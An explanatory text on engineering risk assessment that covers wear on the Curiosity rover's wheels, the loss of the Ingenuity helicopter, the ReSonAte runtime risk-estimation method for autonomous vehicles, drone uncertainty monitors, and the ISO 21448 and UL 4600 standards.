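Images from 2 October 2013 showed a puncture in Curiosity's left front wheel, but the team expected some wear and was not worried. By 24 November, after 4.4 km of driving, the same wheel had a rip larger than any damage in the tests. In December, 13 specialists from several institutions began to investigate. They found that metal fatigue and punctures were both destroying the wheel skin.

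Lakdawalla (2014), in *Curiosity wheel damage*, compares the fatigue in the rover's wheels to bending a paper clip back and forth until it snaps. On hard bedrock, the skin flexes as the wheel rolls and then cracks, often near the points of the zigzag treads. According to NASA, the rover's normal weight and driving force were enough to start these cracks.

Sharp rocks usually punctured a wheel only when they were fixed in the ground and the other wheels pushed the wheel against them. Curiosity's software turned all six wheels at the same speed, but a wheel climbing a rock has further to travel than one on flat ground, so the other five pushed it forward. The suspension arms that hold the front and middle wheels slope downwards, which turned part of that push into a downward force well above the wheel's share of the rover's weight. A loose rock would roll or slide away, but a rock cemented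 into the ground went through the wheel's skin. The rear wheels trail behind their arms and had little damage. In a JPL test, a fixed metal spike pierced a wheel when the rover drove forwards but only dented it when the rover drove backwards.

Lakdawalla writes that no earlier Mars mission had encountered sharp rocks embedded like this. In Business Insider's *NASA Engineer*, project manager Jim Erickson compared the terrain to a bed of nails and said the team had not assumed the rover would drive on it. This is a reasonable defence for the punctures, although NASA points out that wind on Earth carves rocks sharp enough to pierce the skin. It is a weaker defence for the fatigue, because JPL had designed the wheel to drive on flat bedrock, among other surfaces, and a longer test on bare, hard rock would probably have revealed the cracks before launch.

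### How far a wheel can go

After the damage appeared, JPL drove wheels on Earth until they were destroyed. Erickson told Lakdawalla how far a wheel lasted on different kinds of ground.

| Ground | Distance to failure |
|---|---|
| Bedrock with many rocks | About 8 km |
| Many rocks, but no bedrock | 13 to 14 km |
| Bedrock with few rocks | 30 to 40 km or more |
| Smooth or sandy, with few or no rocks | No damage |

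These figures are pessimistic, because the test wheels ran over every rock, while the rover's drivers can steer around the worst ones. But they show why a single figure for wheel life was inadequate. JPL expected Curiosity to drive 10 to 20 km in its main mission. A wheel would easily last that long on some kinds of ground but would fail early on the worst. If wear simply added up, 4 km over rocky bedrock would use half of a wheel's life and 10 km over bedrock with few rocks would use another quarter to a third, while 14 km on sand would use none.

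Damage leads to more damage because, as the skin cracks, the grousers on either side carry more of the load. The tests showed that a grouser is at risk of breaking once cracks cross at least 70% of the skin on both sides of it, measured from the wheel's inner edge to the stiffening ring. Once three grousers have broken, the wheel has used about 60% of its useful distance, according to JPL's *Routine Inspection of Rover Wheel Wear and Tear*. A wheel with all its grousers broken could still turn, but Erickson warned that loose strips of metal might rub against the motor cables and cause a short circuit, which could damage the electronics that also control the antenna.

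### Inspections, routes and new software

*Assessing Mars Curiosity Rover Wheel Damage* (Rankin, Patel and colleagues, 2022) describes how the team inspects the wheels. Cameras on the rover's arm and mast photograph them, the rover drives forward 31 cm to turn each wheel by 72 degrees, and this repeats until the images cover the full circumference. The imaging takes more than two hours on Mars, and engineers then spend one to two weeks measuring every crack. The team first asked for a full inspection about every 100 m, then extended the interval in steps to 1 km as the damage slowed.

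For a time, the drivers also kept most drives under 30 m because they could not identify dangerous rocks in the images beyond that distance. For about three and a half years, the team restricted the rover's autonomous navigation, which could take it over ground that nobody had checked. Geologists mapped the terrain from orbit so that the planners could choose sandier routes. Driving backwards protected the front and middle wheels, but the rover had to turn round before and after each drive, which added about 12 m of wheel travel. The team found that the wear from this extra travel cancelled out the benefit, and stopped prioritising driving backwards except on difficult ground with a safe place to turn.

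To predict future wear, the team rated each type of terrain from 1 to 10. It first rated the bedrock of Mount Sharp, the rover's destination, 6 to 10, then lowered this to 2 to 6 after another 6 km of wear data. Damage was still lower than predicted. Most of the new wear came from pebbles and the occasional unavoidable rock, whatever the type of terrain. The team tried and failed to improve the ratings in 2019 and later stopped using them. Rankin and colleagues consider steering around sharp rocks the most effective way to limit wear.

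The new software, called traction control, reduces the force between the wheels. *Terrain-adaptive wheel speed control on the Curiosity Mars rover* (Toupet, Biesiadecki and colleagues, 2019) describes how it does this without force sensors, which the rover lacks. Eight times a second, the software uses the angles of the suspension arms and the rotation of the rover's body to estimate the slope under each wheel, then calculates how fast each wheel should turn so that none slips. A wheel climbing a rock needs to turn faster than the others, but the wheels already run at top speed on flat ground, so the software slows the other wheels down.

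In tests on Earth, traction control reduced the forces on the leading wheels by 19% and on the middle wheels by 11%. On Mars, the team could measure only motor current, which indicates how hard the motors are working. The average current was 18.7% lower over the first 3.6 km with traction control than over the previous 3.6 km. But the terrain differed, and the figure is hard to reconcile with the reductions for individual wheels, which ranged from 1.4% to 12.4%. The better estimate probably comes from comparing 1 km before and after on the same type of terrain, where the current fell by 8.3% even though the rover was climbing more steeply with traction control on.

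JPL uploaded the software in March 2017, the same month inspectors found the first two broken grousers, both on the left middle wheel. Toupet and colleagues say it was approved for regular use in April, but JPL's *An Algorithm Helps Protect Mars Curiosity's Wheels* (2017) gives the date as 8 June. With the software in use, cracks grew between 29% and 82% more slowly on three of the four front and middle wheels, and about 4% faster on the fourth. Rankin and colleagues say it is difficult to separate the effect of the software from that of easier ground.

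### From a fixed allowance to an updated estimate

The allowance for wear was fixed before launch, based on a test in which the wheel traveled farther than its required distance. After 2013, the team could compare each inspection with a forecast based on the wheels it had destroyed on Earth.

| Distance driven | Forecast of broken grousers on one wheel | Found on the worst wheel |
|---|---|---|
| 16.0 km | 3 | 2 |
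| 19.6 km | 10 | 2 |
| 24 km | 14 | 3, by 26.3 km |

If a wheel's third grouser had broken at 16 km, as forecast, and that break marked 60% of the wheel's useful distance, the wheel would have lasted about 16 / 0.6 = 27 km. Inspectors found the third break on the left middle wheel at about 25 km, which raises the estimate to about 42 km. This rough estimate depends on the 60% figure, which came from test wheels on artificial ground, and on the rover continuing to avoid the worst terrain.

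The team also compares the total length of the cracks on each wheel. On the test wheels, the third grouser broke when the cracks reached an average of 3,200 mm. In August 2021, the left middle wheel had 2,950 mm of cracks and three broken grousers, while the left front wheel had 3,341 mm and none. Crack length is therefore only a rough guide to when a grouser will break, and the team still has to look at the grousers themselves. (ReSonAte, a research system, automates this kind of updating, and its developers tried it on simulated thruster degradation.)

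If 14 grousers break on one wheel, the JPL team will decide whether to break off the damaged inner two-thirds deliberately and drive on the outer rim. *Rimmed Wheel Performance on the Mars Science Laboratory Scarecrow Rover*, by Graser, McGill and colleagues, describes a study of this option using a test rover on Earth. Rankin and colleagues conclude from such tests that Curiosity could drive on a rim indefinitely if it can shed the rest of the wheel safely.

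### Why an average understates late risk

The forecast for Curiosity's wheels had three grousers breaking in the first 16 km and seven more in the next 3.6 km, a tenfold increase in breaks per kilometre. An average rate over the whole distance would have given about the right total but understated the rate over the last 3.6 km nearly fourfold.

The invented parcel yard shows how such an increase affects a risk estimate. Its rate of 0.001 collisions per hour is based on the van's emergency brake failing 5% of the time. Suppose the 5% is an average over four years, during which the brake wears out.

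| Year | Brake failures | Collisions per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.0002 |
| 2 | 2% | 0.0004 |
| 3 | 4% | 0.0008 |
| 4 | 13% | 0.0026 |
| Average | 5% | 0.0010 |

If the yard operates for the same number of hours each year, the average gives the correct total number of collisions, but the yard is 2.6 times as dangerous as average in the fourth year. The brake fails only 2.3% of the time in the first three years, so a manager who checked the 5% figure against the records from those years would conclude that it was cautious, even though it would be far too low the following year.

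The average would be accurate every year for a large fleet with equal numbers of vans of each age. It is wrong for a fleet bought all at once, and for a single machine such as Curiosity. Boeing's estimate for the 787's batteries was also a single rate, so it could not show whether the risk would rise with age. An operator who knows that a part wears out can record its failure rate by age or distance and replace it before the rate rises, but Curiosity's team could only slow the wear.

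### Ingenuity's last flight

Ingenuity weighed less than two kilograms and travelled to Mars with the Perseverance rover. JPL built it to show that powered flight was possible there. JPL planned up to five flights over 30 days, but the helicopter flew for almost three years.

Ingenuity tracked its motion with an inertial measurement unit, which measures acceleration and rotation. NASA explains that the helicopter's software added up these measurements over time to estimate its position, speed and orientation. Small measurement errors also add up. For example, a hypothetical constant error of 0.05 metres per second squared would, after 20 seconds, put the speed estimate off by 1 metre per second and the position estimate off by 10 metres. Ingenuity therefore also had a downward-facing camera. The software tracked distinctive features such as pebbles from one image to the next and used their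 apparent movement to correct the estimate.

JPL had designed Ingenuity's navigation system for flat, pebbly ground. By January 2024, the helicopter had reached an area of steep, smooth sand ripples, where one patch of sand looks much like the next. SpaceNews reported that the navigation system began having trouble on flight 70. On flight 71 it triggered an emergency landing, and the helicopter touched down moving sideways at about 2.5 metres per second, five times the speed it was built for, without apparent damage.

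Flight 72, on 18 January, was a short vertical hop to photograph the area and check the helicopter. According to JPL's *NASA Performs First Aircraft Accident Investigation on Another World* (2024), Ingenuity climbed to 12 metres, hovered, and began to descend 19 seconds into the flight. About a second later, the software could not find enough features to track. By 32 seconds, the helicopter was on the ground and had stopped communicating.

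The investigators' most likely explanation is that Ingenuity again landed with a high sideways speed, this time on the slope of a ripple. The impact made it pitch and roll so quickly that the spinning blades bent beyond their design limits. All four snapped at their weakest point, about a third of the way in from the tip. The damaged rotor then shook hard enough to tear off the rest of one blade, and the demand for power cut off communications.

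The team first suspected that the blades had hit the ground. Similar breaks on all four blades and a structural analysis persuaded the investigators that bending was the cause. With only limited data, they could not rule out that fatigue or hidden damage from flight 71 had weakened the blades, which might then have broken just before touchdown.

On an earlier flight, flight 6 in May 2021, faulty navigation data made the helicopter tilt by more than 20 degrees, but it landed safely. IEEE Spectrum's *Mars Helicopter Lands Safely After Serious Inflight Anomaly* attributes the safe landing to a decision to design the software to stop using the camera just before landing, in case the rotors stirred up dust. This protects a landing only if the speed estimate is good when the software stops using the camera. On flight 72, the tracking failed near the start of the descent, which left about 12 seconds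 for errors to grow.

### Gradual wear and sudden failure

Curiosity and Ingenuity both operated outside the conditions their designers had assumed, but inspection could help only Curiosity in time. Rocks fixed in place damaged its wheels over many kilometres, so the team had time to measure the damage and change how it drove the rover. Even a perfect inspection of Ingenuity's camera before flight 72 would have found no fault, because the problem was the sand below it. To detect that problem, the team had to monitor how many features the software was tracking. A warning appeared in those data on flight 70, two flights before the last.

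The helicopter's record was little help either. The 3/T rule used for failure-free battery hours puts the risk of losing a machine that has survived 71 flights below about 4% per flight. But Ingenuity had made most of those flights over rocky ground, so the figure is almost no guide to the risk over smooth ripples.

The team had accepted this kind of risk. One member recalls in The Space Review that most colleagues wanted to keep pushing the helicopter's limits, even if it crashed, because it was there to teach them about flight on Mars. This policy is sensible for an experimental aircraft with nobody on board or below, but it would be indefensible for a robotaxi.

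Design margins kept both machines going well beyond what the analysis had covered. Curiosity's wheels had to survive landing with a torn skin, so they could also keep driving with one. Tests suggest that a wheel works almost normally until all 19 grousers have broken. Ingenuity survived one landing at five times its design speed. Such margins are useful because they don't depend on predicting what will go wrong. However, a long life is weak evidence of good analysis, because engineers usually set a mission length they are confident the machine will exceed.

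NASA's review recommends larger margins wherever engineers do not understand the environment. For Perseverance, JPL made the wheel skin more than twice as thick as Curiosity's and increased the number of grousers from 19 to 48. Perseverance showed no wheel damage in its first 2.7 km, but Curiosity had driven further than that before anyone noticed serious damage.

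## ReSonAte: recalculating risk while the system runs

Curiosity's engineers took a week or two to measure the wheels at each inspection, then revised their forecast of wear. A driverless car needs a new risk estimate within moments of a camera failing or heavy rain starting. *ReSonAte* (Hartsell, Ramakrishna and colleagues, 2021), short for Runtime Safety Evaluation in Autonomous Systems, describes a program that recalculates the risk of a collision several times a second. The Vanderbilt University group tested the program on a simulated car and a simulated underwater vehicle.

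ReSonAte starts from the bow-tie diagram that engineers draw before deployment. It keeps the diagram's threats, barriers and consequences but replaces the fixed numbers with functions of current conditions.

### A bow-tie with changing numbers

The present conditions, or state, have three parts: the faults in the system, such as a dead radar; the environment, such as the amount of rain; and the outputs of monitors, which are programs that check, for example, whether a camera image is blurred. Each threat t has a rate R(t | s), the number of times per minute it should occur in state s. Each barrier b has a probability P(b | s) of stopping the event in that state. The rate of the top event is

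R(top | s) = sum over all threats of R(t | s) × [1 − P(b₁ | s)] × [1 − P(b₂ | s)] × …,

where b₁, b₂ and so on are the barriers between that threat and the top event. The rate of the consequence is

R(consequence | s) = R(top | s) × [1 − P(b | s)] × …,

with one factor for each barrier on the right of the diagram.

The simulated car faces two threats, a pedestrian crossing the road and another vehicle in its path. A neural network that drives from camera images is the first barrier against both. If the network fails to slow the car, the car approaches the obstruction too fast, which is the top event. The last barrier is an emergency brake that uses radar instead of the cameras.

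Suppose, with invented numbers, that pedestrians cross 0.5 times a minute and vehicles get in the way once a minute. The network handles 90% of each, and the emergency brake handles 80% of what remains. The top event then occurs 0.5 × 0.1 + 1 × 0.1 = 0.15 times a minute, and collisions occur 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.03 times a minute. If the radar fails, the emergency brake no longer works and the collision rate rises to 0.15 per minute.

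ReSonAte uses the formula 1 − e^(−λt) to convert a collision rate λ into the chance of at least one collision in time t. Over one minute, the radar failure raises that chance from about 3% to 14%. The table also includes a case in which a covered camera reduces the network's success rate to 60%.

| State | Network succeeds | Emergency brake succeeds | Collisions per minute | Chance within a minute |
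|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything works | 90% | 80% | 0.03 | 3% |
| Radar failed | 90% | 0% | 0.15 | 14% |
| Camera covered | 60% | 80% | 0.12 | 11% |
| Both faults | 60% | 0% | 0.60 | 45% |

A fixed diagram would give 0.03 in every row. The radar fault alone multiplies the rate by five and the camera fault by four, so together they multiply it by 20. Engineers set a maximum acceptable rate for each severity class, and the vehicle can switch to a safer plan when the estimate exceeds it. The test car would stop, and the test underwater vehicle would surface.

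When the state is uncertain, the program can also weight each possible state by its probability. But the published formula for the consequence averages the two sides of the diagram separately and multiplies the averages, so the result is too low when the same conditions weaken barriers on both sides. Suppose the weather is clear half the time, with 0.1 top events a minute and a brake that fails 10% of the time. The other half of the time it rains, with 0.5 top events a minute and a brake that fails 50% of the time. The true average is (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.5) / 2 = 0.13 collisions a minute, but the formula gives 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. The car experiments avoid this problem because Hartsell and colleagues assume that the conditions are known.

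### How simulation supplies the probabilities

The researchers ran 300 simulated scenes to estimate how often the network copes with a vehicle in the car's path. Each scene contained that threat once and no other, while the weather and camera faults varied. They counted the barrier as having failed if the car approached the vehicle too fast.

The network's success depends on seven monitor outputs. Six are yes-or-no answers, because each of the three cameras has one detector for blur and one for an obstructed view. For these, the researchers used Laplace's rule of succession:

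P(b | s) = 1 − (k + 1) / (n + 2),

where n is the number of scenes with a given answer and k is the number of those in which the barrier failed. If the left camera was covered in 48 scenes and the network failed in 14 of them, the estimated success rate would be 1 − 15/50 = 70%. The added 1 and 2 prevent a small sample from producing certainty. With no failures in 48 scenes, the rule still gives a failure probability of 1/50, or 2%. Even 300 scenes without a failure would bring it down only to about 0.3%.

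The seventh output is a score for how unfamiliar the camera images look. It comes from a second neural network, which the researchers trained to compress and reconstruct 6,000 images of clear and rainy scenes. This network reconstructs familiar images well and unfamiliar ones badly, so a large error suggests that the images also differ from those the driving network was trained on. Because the score is continuous, the researchers fitted a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve, to relate it to the barrier's probability of success.

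The six yes-or-no answers alone have 64 possible combinations, so 300 scenes provide fewer than five per combination on average. The researchers therefore estimated the effect of each output separately and combined the results by assuming that the outputs are independent. For two outputs, the formula is

P(b | s₁, s₂) = P(b | s₁) × P(b | s₂) / P(b).

If the network succeeds in 90% of all scenes, 70% of scenes with the left camera covered and 60% of scenes with the centre camera blurred, the formula gives a success rate of 0.7 × 0.6 / 0.9, or 47%, for scenes with both faults.

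This shortcut saves a lot of simulation, but it can produce probabilities above 100%. If a barrier succeeds in 80% of all scenes, 95% of those without blur and 95% of those without an obstruction, the formula gives it a 113% chance of success when neither fault is present. Engineers would have to cap such values or use a more careful calculation.

The estimates also depend on the simulator. For example, the emergency brake becomes less reliable as rain increases because the simulated radar gets noisier. If a real radar responded differently, the program would calculate the wrong risk without any sign of a fault.

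### The driving results

The researchers tested ReSonAte in 46 scenes with random amounts of cloud, rain and standing water. They also brightened, blurred or partly blacked out some of the camera images. In one scene, the images became too bright after 27 seconds and the car crashed at 38 seconds, so a prompt warning would have left up to 11 seconds to stop.

The tests produced 608 data points, each pairing the average estimated collision rate in a simulated run with the number of collisions that occurred. Hartsell and colleagues checked whether the changing estimate explained these results better than a fixed rate by comparing their likelihoods, the probability each model gives to the results that occurred. A fixed rate of 0.829 collisions per minute, the average over all the runs, had a log likelihood of −740.7. ReSonAte's changing rate had a higher log likelihood, −709.8, which means it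 fit the results better.

The paper calls the gap of 30.9 a likelihood ratio, but it is the difference between the log-likelihoods. The ratio itself is e^30.9, or about 26 trillion, which is so large because it accumulates over 608 outcomes. The estimate clearly contains information about the risk, but for a typical outcome, the changing rate made the result only about 5% more probable.

The comparison favors the fixed rate in one respect, because the researchers calculated 0.829 from the same collisions they tested it on. No fixed rate chosen beforehand would have done better. But a single rate is a weak baseline when the scenes were deliberately made to differ. A simple table with separate rates for dry weather, rain and camera faults would have been a better test of whether the bow-tie adds anything. Some of the test scenes may also not have been new, since the paper describes generating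 46 scenes and using a few of them to estimate the probabilities.

ReSonAte tended to overestimate the risk when its estimate exceeded one collision per minute. This may be partly because the multiplication can count the same difficulty twice when two monitors respond to it. The error matters little in practice, since a car should already have stopped by the time its estimated risk is that high.

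The collision rate in these tests is a more serious limitation. A rate of 0.829 per minute means a crash every 72 seconds, but Hartsell and colleagues acknowledge that a finished product would have accidents only in rare combinations of conditions. If a barrier fails once in 10,000 encounters, there is a 97% chance of seeing no failures in 300 random scenes. Laplace's rule would then put the failure probability 33 times too high, and the car might stop far too often. Hartsell and colleagues suggest choosing simulated scenes that are more likely to reveal failures, which the group explored in *Risk-Aware Scene Sampling for Dynamic Assurance of Autonomous Systems* (2022).

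Each risk calculation took only 0.3 milliseconds, but the monitors that supply its inputs were much slower. They lengthened the car's processing cycle from 0.024 to 0.217 seconds, even on a desktop computer with four graphics processors. Hartsell and colleagues note that such vehicles often have deadlines of tens of milliseconds. At 25 mph, a car travels about 0.3 metres in 0.024 seconds and 2.4 metres in 0.217 seconds. The program also smooths its estimate over the last 20 values, which span more than four seconds at 0.217 seconds per cycle, so a sudden danger would take time to show fully in the result.

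### The underwater vehicle

The second test system was a small underwater vehicle with six thrusters, which followed a pipeline on the seabed and avoided obstacles. An obstacle closer than 30 metres counted as a threat, and one closer than 5 metres counted as the top event. The researchers estimated the probabilities from 350 simulations in which they varied the size of the obstacle, its distance and the condition of one thruster.

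In the reported example, that thruster's efficiency falls to 60% after 45 seconds, and the estimated likelihood of a collision rises to 0.25. The vehicle's software detects the loss and redistributes the work among the thrusters, and the estimate then falls to 0.15. A fixed analysis would not have shown either change.

Hartsell and colleagues call these results preliminary. The estimate moves in the expected direction, but they don't compare it with the number of collisions, as they do for the car, so it is unclear whether 0.25 and 0.15 are accurate.

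### What the recalculation leaves out

Every threat and barrier in ReSonAte comes from the design-time hazard analysis. In the invented parcel yard, workers crouched behind parked vans where the sensors could not detect them. If the bow-tie omits this threat, ReSonAte will keep the threat's rate at zero, however often it recalculates. It could also calculate a falling risk even when a barrier, such as Cruise's pull-over manoeuvre, creates a new hazard.

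Gautham, Bakirtzis and colleagues (2022), in *STPA-driven Multilevel Runtime Monitoring for In-time Hazard Detection*, systematically derive monitors for an automatic emergency brake from the causes of unsafe commands that STPA identifies. They place each monitor where its cause would first appear, whether in the sensor data, the messages between components, or the controller's calculations, so it can catch a problem before it reaches the brakes. The method provides no monitor for causes that the analysts overlooked.

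ReSonAte also assumes that barriers fail independently, but only within a given state, which is a weaker assumption than an ordinary bow-tie makes. In the yard, where fog disables both barriers, ReSonAte could set the effectiveness of both to zero when it receives a fog reading, giving a rate of 2 collisions an hour while the fog lasts. Without that reading, it would underestimate the risk just as the fixed diagram does. The assumption is therefore reasonable only for shared causes that the engineers have included in the state.

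The score for unfamiliar images is the only part of ReSonAte that might respond to a condition nobody listed. Hartsell and colleagues report that it detected overly bright scenes with an F1 score of 98%, a measure that accounts for both missed detections and false alarms. But they had chosen brightness in advance as a test, so the result is little evidence of how well it would detect fallen trees, unusual vehicles or people in strange positions.

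Some failures may produce no unusual signal inside the system. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (2026) deals with object detectors that miss people while their internal features look normal. It compares the detector with a separate, broadly trained model, and a mismatch between the two may reveal the failure. The review *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) recommends monitoring the sensor data, the context, the flow of data, the model and its outputs. In Tempe, for instance, Uber's sensors tracked Elaine Herzberg throughout, so a check for blurred or obstructed images would probably have found nothing. A monitor that counted how often the system changed its label for her would have had a better chance of detecting the problem.

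An unfamiliar image can also be harmless, and a car that stopped for every one would soon be useless. Lin and Dutta (2025), in *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*, argue for predicting the danger directly. Their monitor forecasts the vehicle's path, checks whether it breaks a safety rule, such as avoiding collisions, and keeps learning as conditions change. They tested it on a small model car with fixed obstacles and on a race car among moving ones. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) similarly argues that a monitor should intervene only when a perception error is hazardous.

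A more general approach measures how well the system's model fits its observations. In *Using Surprise Index for Competency Assessment in Autonomous Decision-Making*, Ratheesh, Dagan and colleagues (2023) add up the probabilities of all observations that are less likely under the model than the actual one. This sum, the surprise index, lies between 0 and 1, and a low value means the observation was surprising. For a normally distributed measurement, a value two standard deviations from the mean has an index of about 0.05, and a value three standard deviations away has an index of about 0.003. They derived an exact formula for normal distributions and applied it to a simulated spacecraft that has to keep to its orbit.

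This index is consistent with Gansch and Adee's suggestion that surprise is a rough guide to gaps in a model. It can show that the model fits poorly even when nobody has identified the cause. But it doesn't identify the missing threat or estimate how dangerous it is, so ReSonAte couldn't just add that threat to the bow-tie. The index also works only when an observation differs from the prediction, so the worker whom no sensor can detect causes no surprise until the van hits them.

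### Whether a drone's uncertainty predicts unsafe flight

Khatiri, Mohammadi Amin and colleagues (2025), in *When Uncertainty Leads to Unsafety*, tested how useful a drone's uncertainty is as a warning sign. They simulated about 5,000 flights with PX4, a widely used open-source autopilot, and placed boxes in the drone's way so that they were hard to avoid. They counted the drone as uncertain if it hesitated, turned back and forth or otherwise received inconsistent steering commands.

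Three of the researchers labelled each of the 731 flights in two sets as certain or uncertain and as safe or unsafe. They settled disagreements by majority vote. They counted a flight as unsafe if the drone came within 1 metre of an obstacle, or within 3 metres on a path that looked likely to end in a collision.

The team also built a monitor that takes only the drone's heading commands as input. Like ReSonAte's image monitor, it uses a neural network that reconstructs its input. It examines the commands in five-second windows and raises an alarm when the average reconstruction error over four windows is too high.

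| | First set (189 flights) | Second set (542 flights) |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertain flights that were unsafe | 16 of 32 (50%) | 123 of 166 (74%) |
| Certain flights that were unsafe | 9 of 157 (6%) | 15 of 376 (4%) |
| Unsafe flights with an alarm | 13 of 25 (52%) | 120 of 138 (87%) |
| Flights with an alarm that were unsafe | 13 of 30 (43%) | 120 of 162 (74%) |

The monitor was good at recognising uncertainty, and at least 90% of its alarms in each set were for flights that the researchers had also labelled uncertain. It was less good at predicting danger, because some uncertain drone flights were safe and some with little uncertainty passed too close to a box. Between 11% and 36% of the unsafe flights showed no significant uncertainty, so even a perfect uncertainty detector would have missed them.

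Khatiri and colleagues conclude that uncertainty and danger are moderately linked. Their results look more useful for estimating the probability that a flight is unsafe than for deciding whether it is. Flights flagged as uncertain were about nine times as likely to be unsafe as other flights in the first set, and about 19 times as likely in the second. A program such as ReSonAte could use that difference to raise its risk estimate without stopping every flagged drone. The alarms came on average 42 to 50 seconds before the drone got within 1 metre of an obstacle.

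These results probably overstate how well the method would work in practice. The same people judged safety and certainty from the same plots, so an erratic path may have influenced both labels. The simulated flights had no wind or moving obstacles, and the researchers had made them unusually difficult. If one flight in 1,000 were unsafe and the monitor's detection and false alarm rates were the same as in the second set, fewer than 1% of its alarms would be correct. The false alarm rate would presumably be lower on easy flights, but a pilot supervising up to 20 drones, as US regulators have allowed at one test site, could still receive many needless warnings.

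### Learning between journeys

ReSonAte changes its risk estimate during a journey, but it keeps using the probabilities estimated from simulations, even if the emergency brake fails more often than the simulations predicted. Hartsell and colleagues leave updating these probabilities with operational data for future work.

*Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (Denney and Pai, 2024) shows how such an update could work. In 2015, Denney and Pai had proposed dynamic safety cases with Ibrahim Habli. These safety cases change as evidence arrives from operation, so that they continue to describe the system as people actually use it. Denney and Pai are mainly concerned with practical drift, in which operators gradually relax safeguards to save time, have no accident, and conclude that nothing has changed. Uber's decision to remove the second person from its test cars is a similar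 example.

Denney and Pai's example is an aircraft that taxis by itself, using a neural network to follow the runway's centre line. If the markings are hard to see, a barrier should switch the network off. The barrier worked in 24 of 32 tests before service, or 75%. The airport then lets the aircraft drift further before the barrier acts, to get it off the runway sooner, and the barrier fails to meet its original requirement in 4 of 10 taxi operations. Denney and Pai combine the new results with the old ones using Bayes' rule, which here amounts to adding the new successes and trials to the earlier totals.

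| | Before service | After 10 operations |
|---|---|---|
| Markings obscured | 10 / 200 = 5.0% | 14 / 210 = 6.7% |
| Barrier works | 24 / 32 = 75% | 30 / 42 = 71% |
| Aircraft leaves the side of the runway | 1.6 in 100,000 | 2.4 in 100,000 |

The risk is now 1.49 times the original figure, although it still falls into the same broad class, "low". If the airport also delays the emergency braking, the probability rises to about 24 in 100,000, which is 15 times the original and above the permitted level. The ratio can therefore show that the risk has drifted before any aircraft leaves the runway.

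The example is inconsistent, though, because it counts the markings as obscured only on the four occasions when the barrier failed, but also counts six successes, which would require six more occasions. If the barrier had to act 10 times, the update should include 10 cases of obscured markings. If it had to act only four times, it failed every time. Either way, the ratio would be higher, at roughly 2.1 or 1.7 respectively. This kind of update depends on counting both how often a barrier was needed and how often it failed.

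Denney and Pai's software also passes only the average of each probability through the diagram, so the result doesn't show how uncertain it is. ReSonAte has the same gap. Herd and Heinemann (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, keep track of uncertainty by dividing confidence in a claim into belief, disbelief and what remains undecided. With r favourable observations and s unfavourable ones,

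belief = r / (r + s + 2), disbelief = s / (r + s + 2), uncertainty = 2 / (r + s + 2).

The example in ReSonAte is a program that detects traffic cones at roadworks. In tests, it found 2,334 cones and missed 106, which gives a belief of about 0.956, a disbelief of 0.043 and very little uncertainty. Some uncertainty is then added by hand to allow for doubts about the quality of the test data. During a simulated drive, ReSonAte checks the images in groups of 10 and counts an image as a violation if the program misses at least half of the cones within a set distance. If two of the 10 images are violations, the belief from that group is 8/12, or 0.67, and the disbelief and uncertainty are 0.17 each.

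Herd and Heinemann then combine each group with the existing confidence. Good results raise that confidence slowly, but violations lower it at once, and by more than Bayes' rule would. This caution makes sense for a safety warning, but it means the result is no longer a direct estimate of how often the program fails. An engineer could use it to decide when to investigate, but should be wary of entering it in a bow-tie as a barrier's probability of success.

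The method also requires the cones' true positions. The simulator supplies these, but a car on the road has no independent record of the cones it has missed. An operator would need a substitute, such as another sensor or a later review of the recordings, and any substitute would have its own errors. Denney and Pai's method has the same problem whenever a barrier fails unnoticed.

Later work has not closed all these gaps. *CUBICS* (2026) notes that runtime monitoring usually reports only whether a system has broken a constraint, and that the system may be unsure whether it is in rain or darkness. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) criticises earlier runtime methods for their weak links to the checks engineers carried out during design.

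Software that acts on a new risk estimate also needs its own hazard analysis. Diemert and Weber point out that existing methods tend to examine the system that does the work and neglect the software that adjusts it. They distinguish four kinds of adjustment: those that don't affect safety, those engineers have shown to be safe in all conditions, those safe only in certain conditions, and those whose safety the system must assess while running. The last kind needs a dynamic safety case. Even stopping a car when the estimated risk is high may be unsafe, because a false alarm could stop it in a fast lane.

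## ISO 21448 and UL 4600: standards that expect unknown scenarios

ReSonAte recalculates risk only for the threats that engineers put in the bow-tie. ISO 21448, an international standard for road vehicles, requires developers to search for dangerous situations missing from their analysis and to show, before release, that the risk from any they have not found is acceptable. UL 4600, an American standard for driverless vehicles and other autonomous products, relies more on checks in service. Developers write down why they consider the vehicle safe, then keep measuring whether those reasons still hold.

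### Danger without a failure

ISO 26262, the standard for malfunctions, starts from a description of what the vehicle should do. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025), which describes how BMW validated its first system that lets the driver look away from the road, uses potholes to show the problem with this approach. If nobody has written a requirement to slow down on a bad surface, a car that hits a pothole at full speed is not malfunctioning, so an analysis under ISO 26262 will produce no countermeasure.

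ISO 21448 covers the "safety of the intended functionality", or SOTIF. It deals with hazards caused by two kinds of functional insufficiency. An insufficiency of specification is a gap in the requirements, like the missing rule about potholes. A performance insufficiency is a technical limit, such as a camera that cannot make out a dark object at night. Either can stay harmless until a particular circumstance on the road, called a triggering condition, makes it cause hazardous behaviour. In Tempe, Uber's software did not assign goals to pedestrians away from crossings, which was a gap in its specification. The triggering condition was a woman pushing a bicycle across the road.

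The two standards can treat the same hazard differently. In *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues at the chipmaker Qualcomm (2026) analysed a system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on suitable roads. If the software wrongly judges a road suitable, the driver may let go where the car still needs steering. The team put this hazard in severity class S2 and controllability class C2, but under ISO 26262 it got only the lowest rating, QM, which they attribute to the driver's responsibility for the car. By the addition rule for integrity levels, those classes give QM only if the situation is also uncommon (exposure class E2 or lower).

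At this stage of ISO 21448, developers can set aside a hazard, even a rare one, only if people can generally control it or if it causes no harm. The hands-off error meets neither condition, so developers have to assess its residual risk.

### One scenario through the four areas

ISO 21448 sorts scenarios by whether the developers know about them and whether the vehicle would behave hazardously in them.

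| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 1 | Area 2 |
| Unknown | Area 4 | Area 3 |

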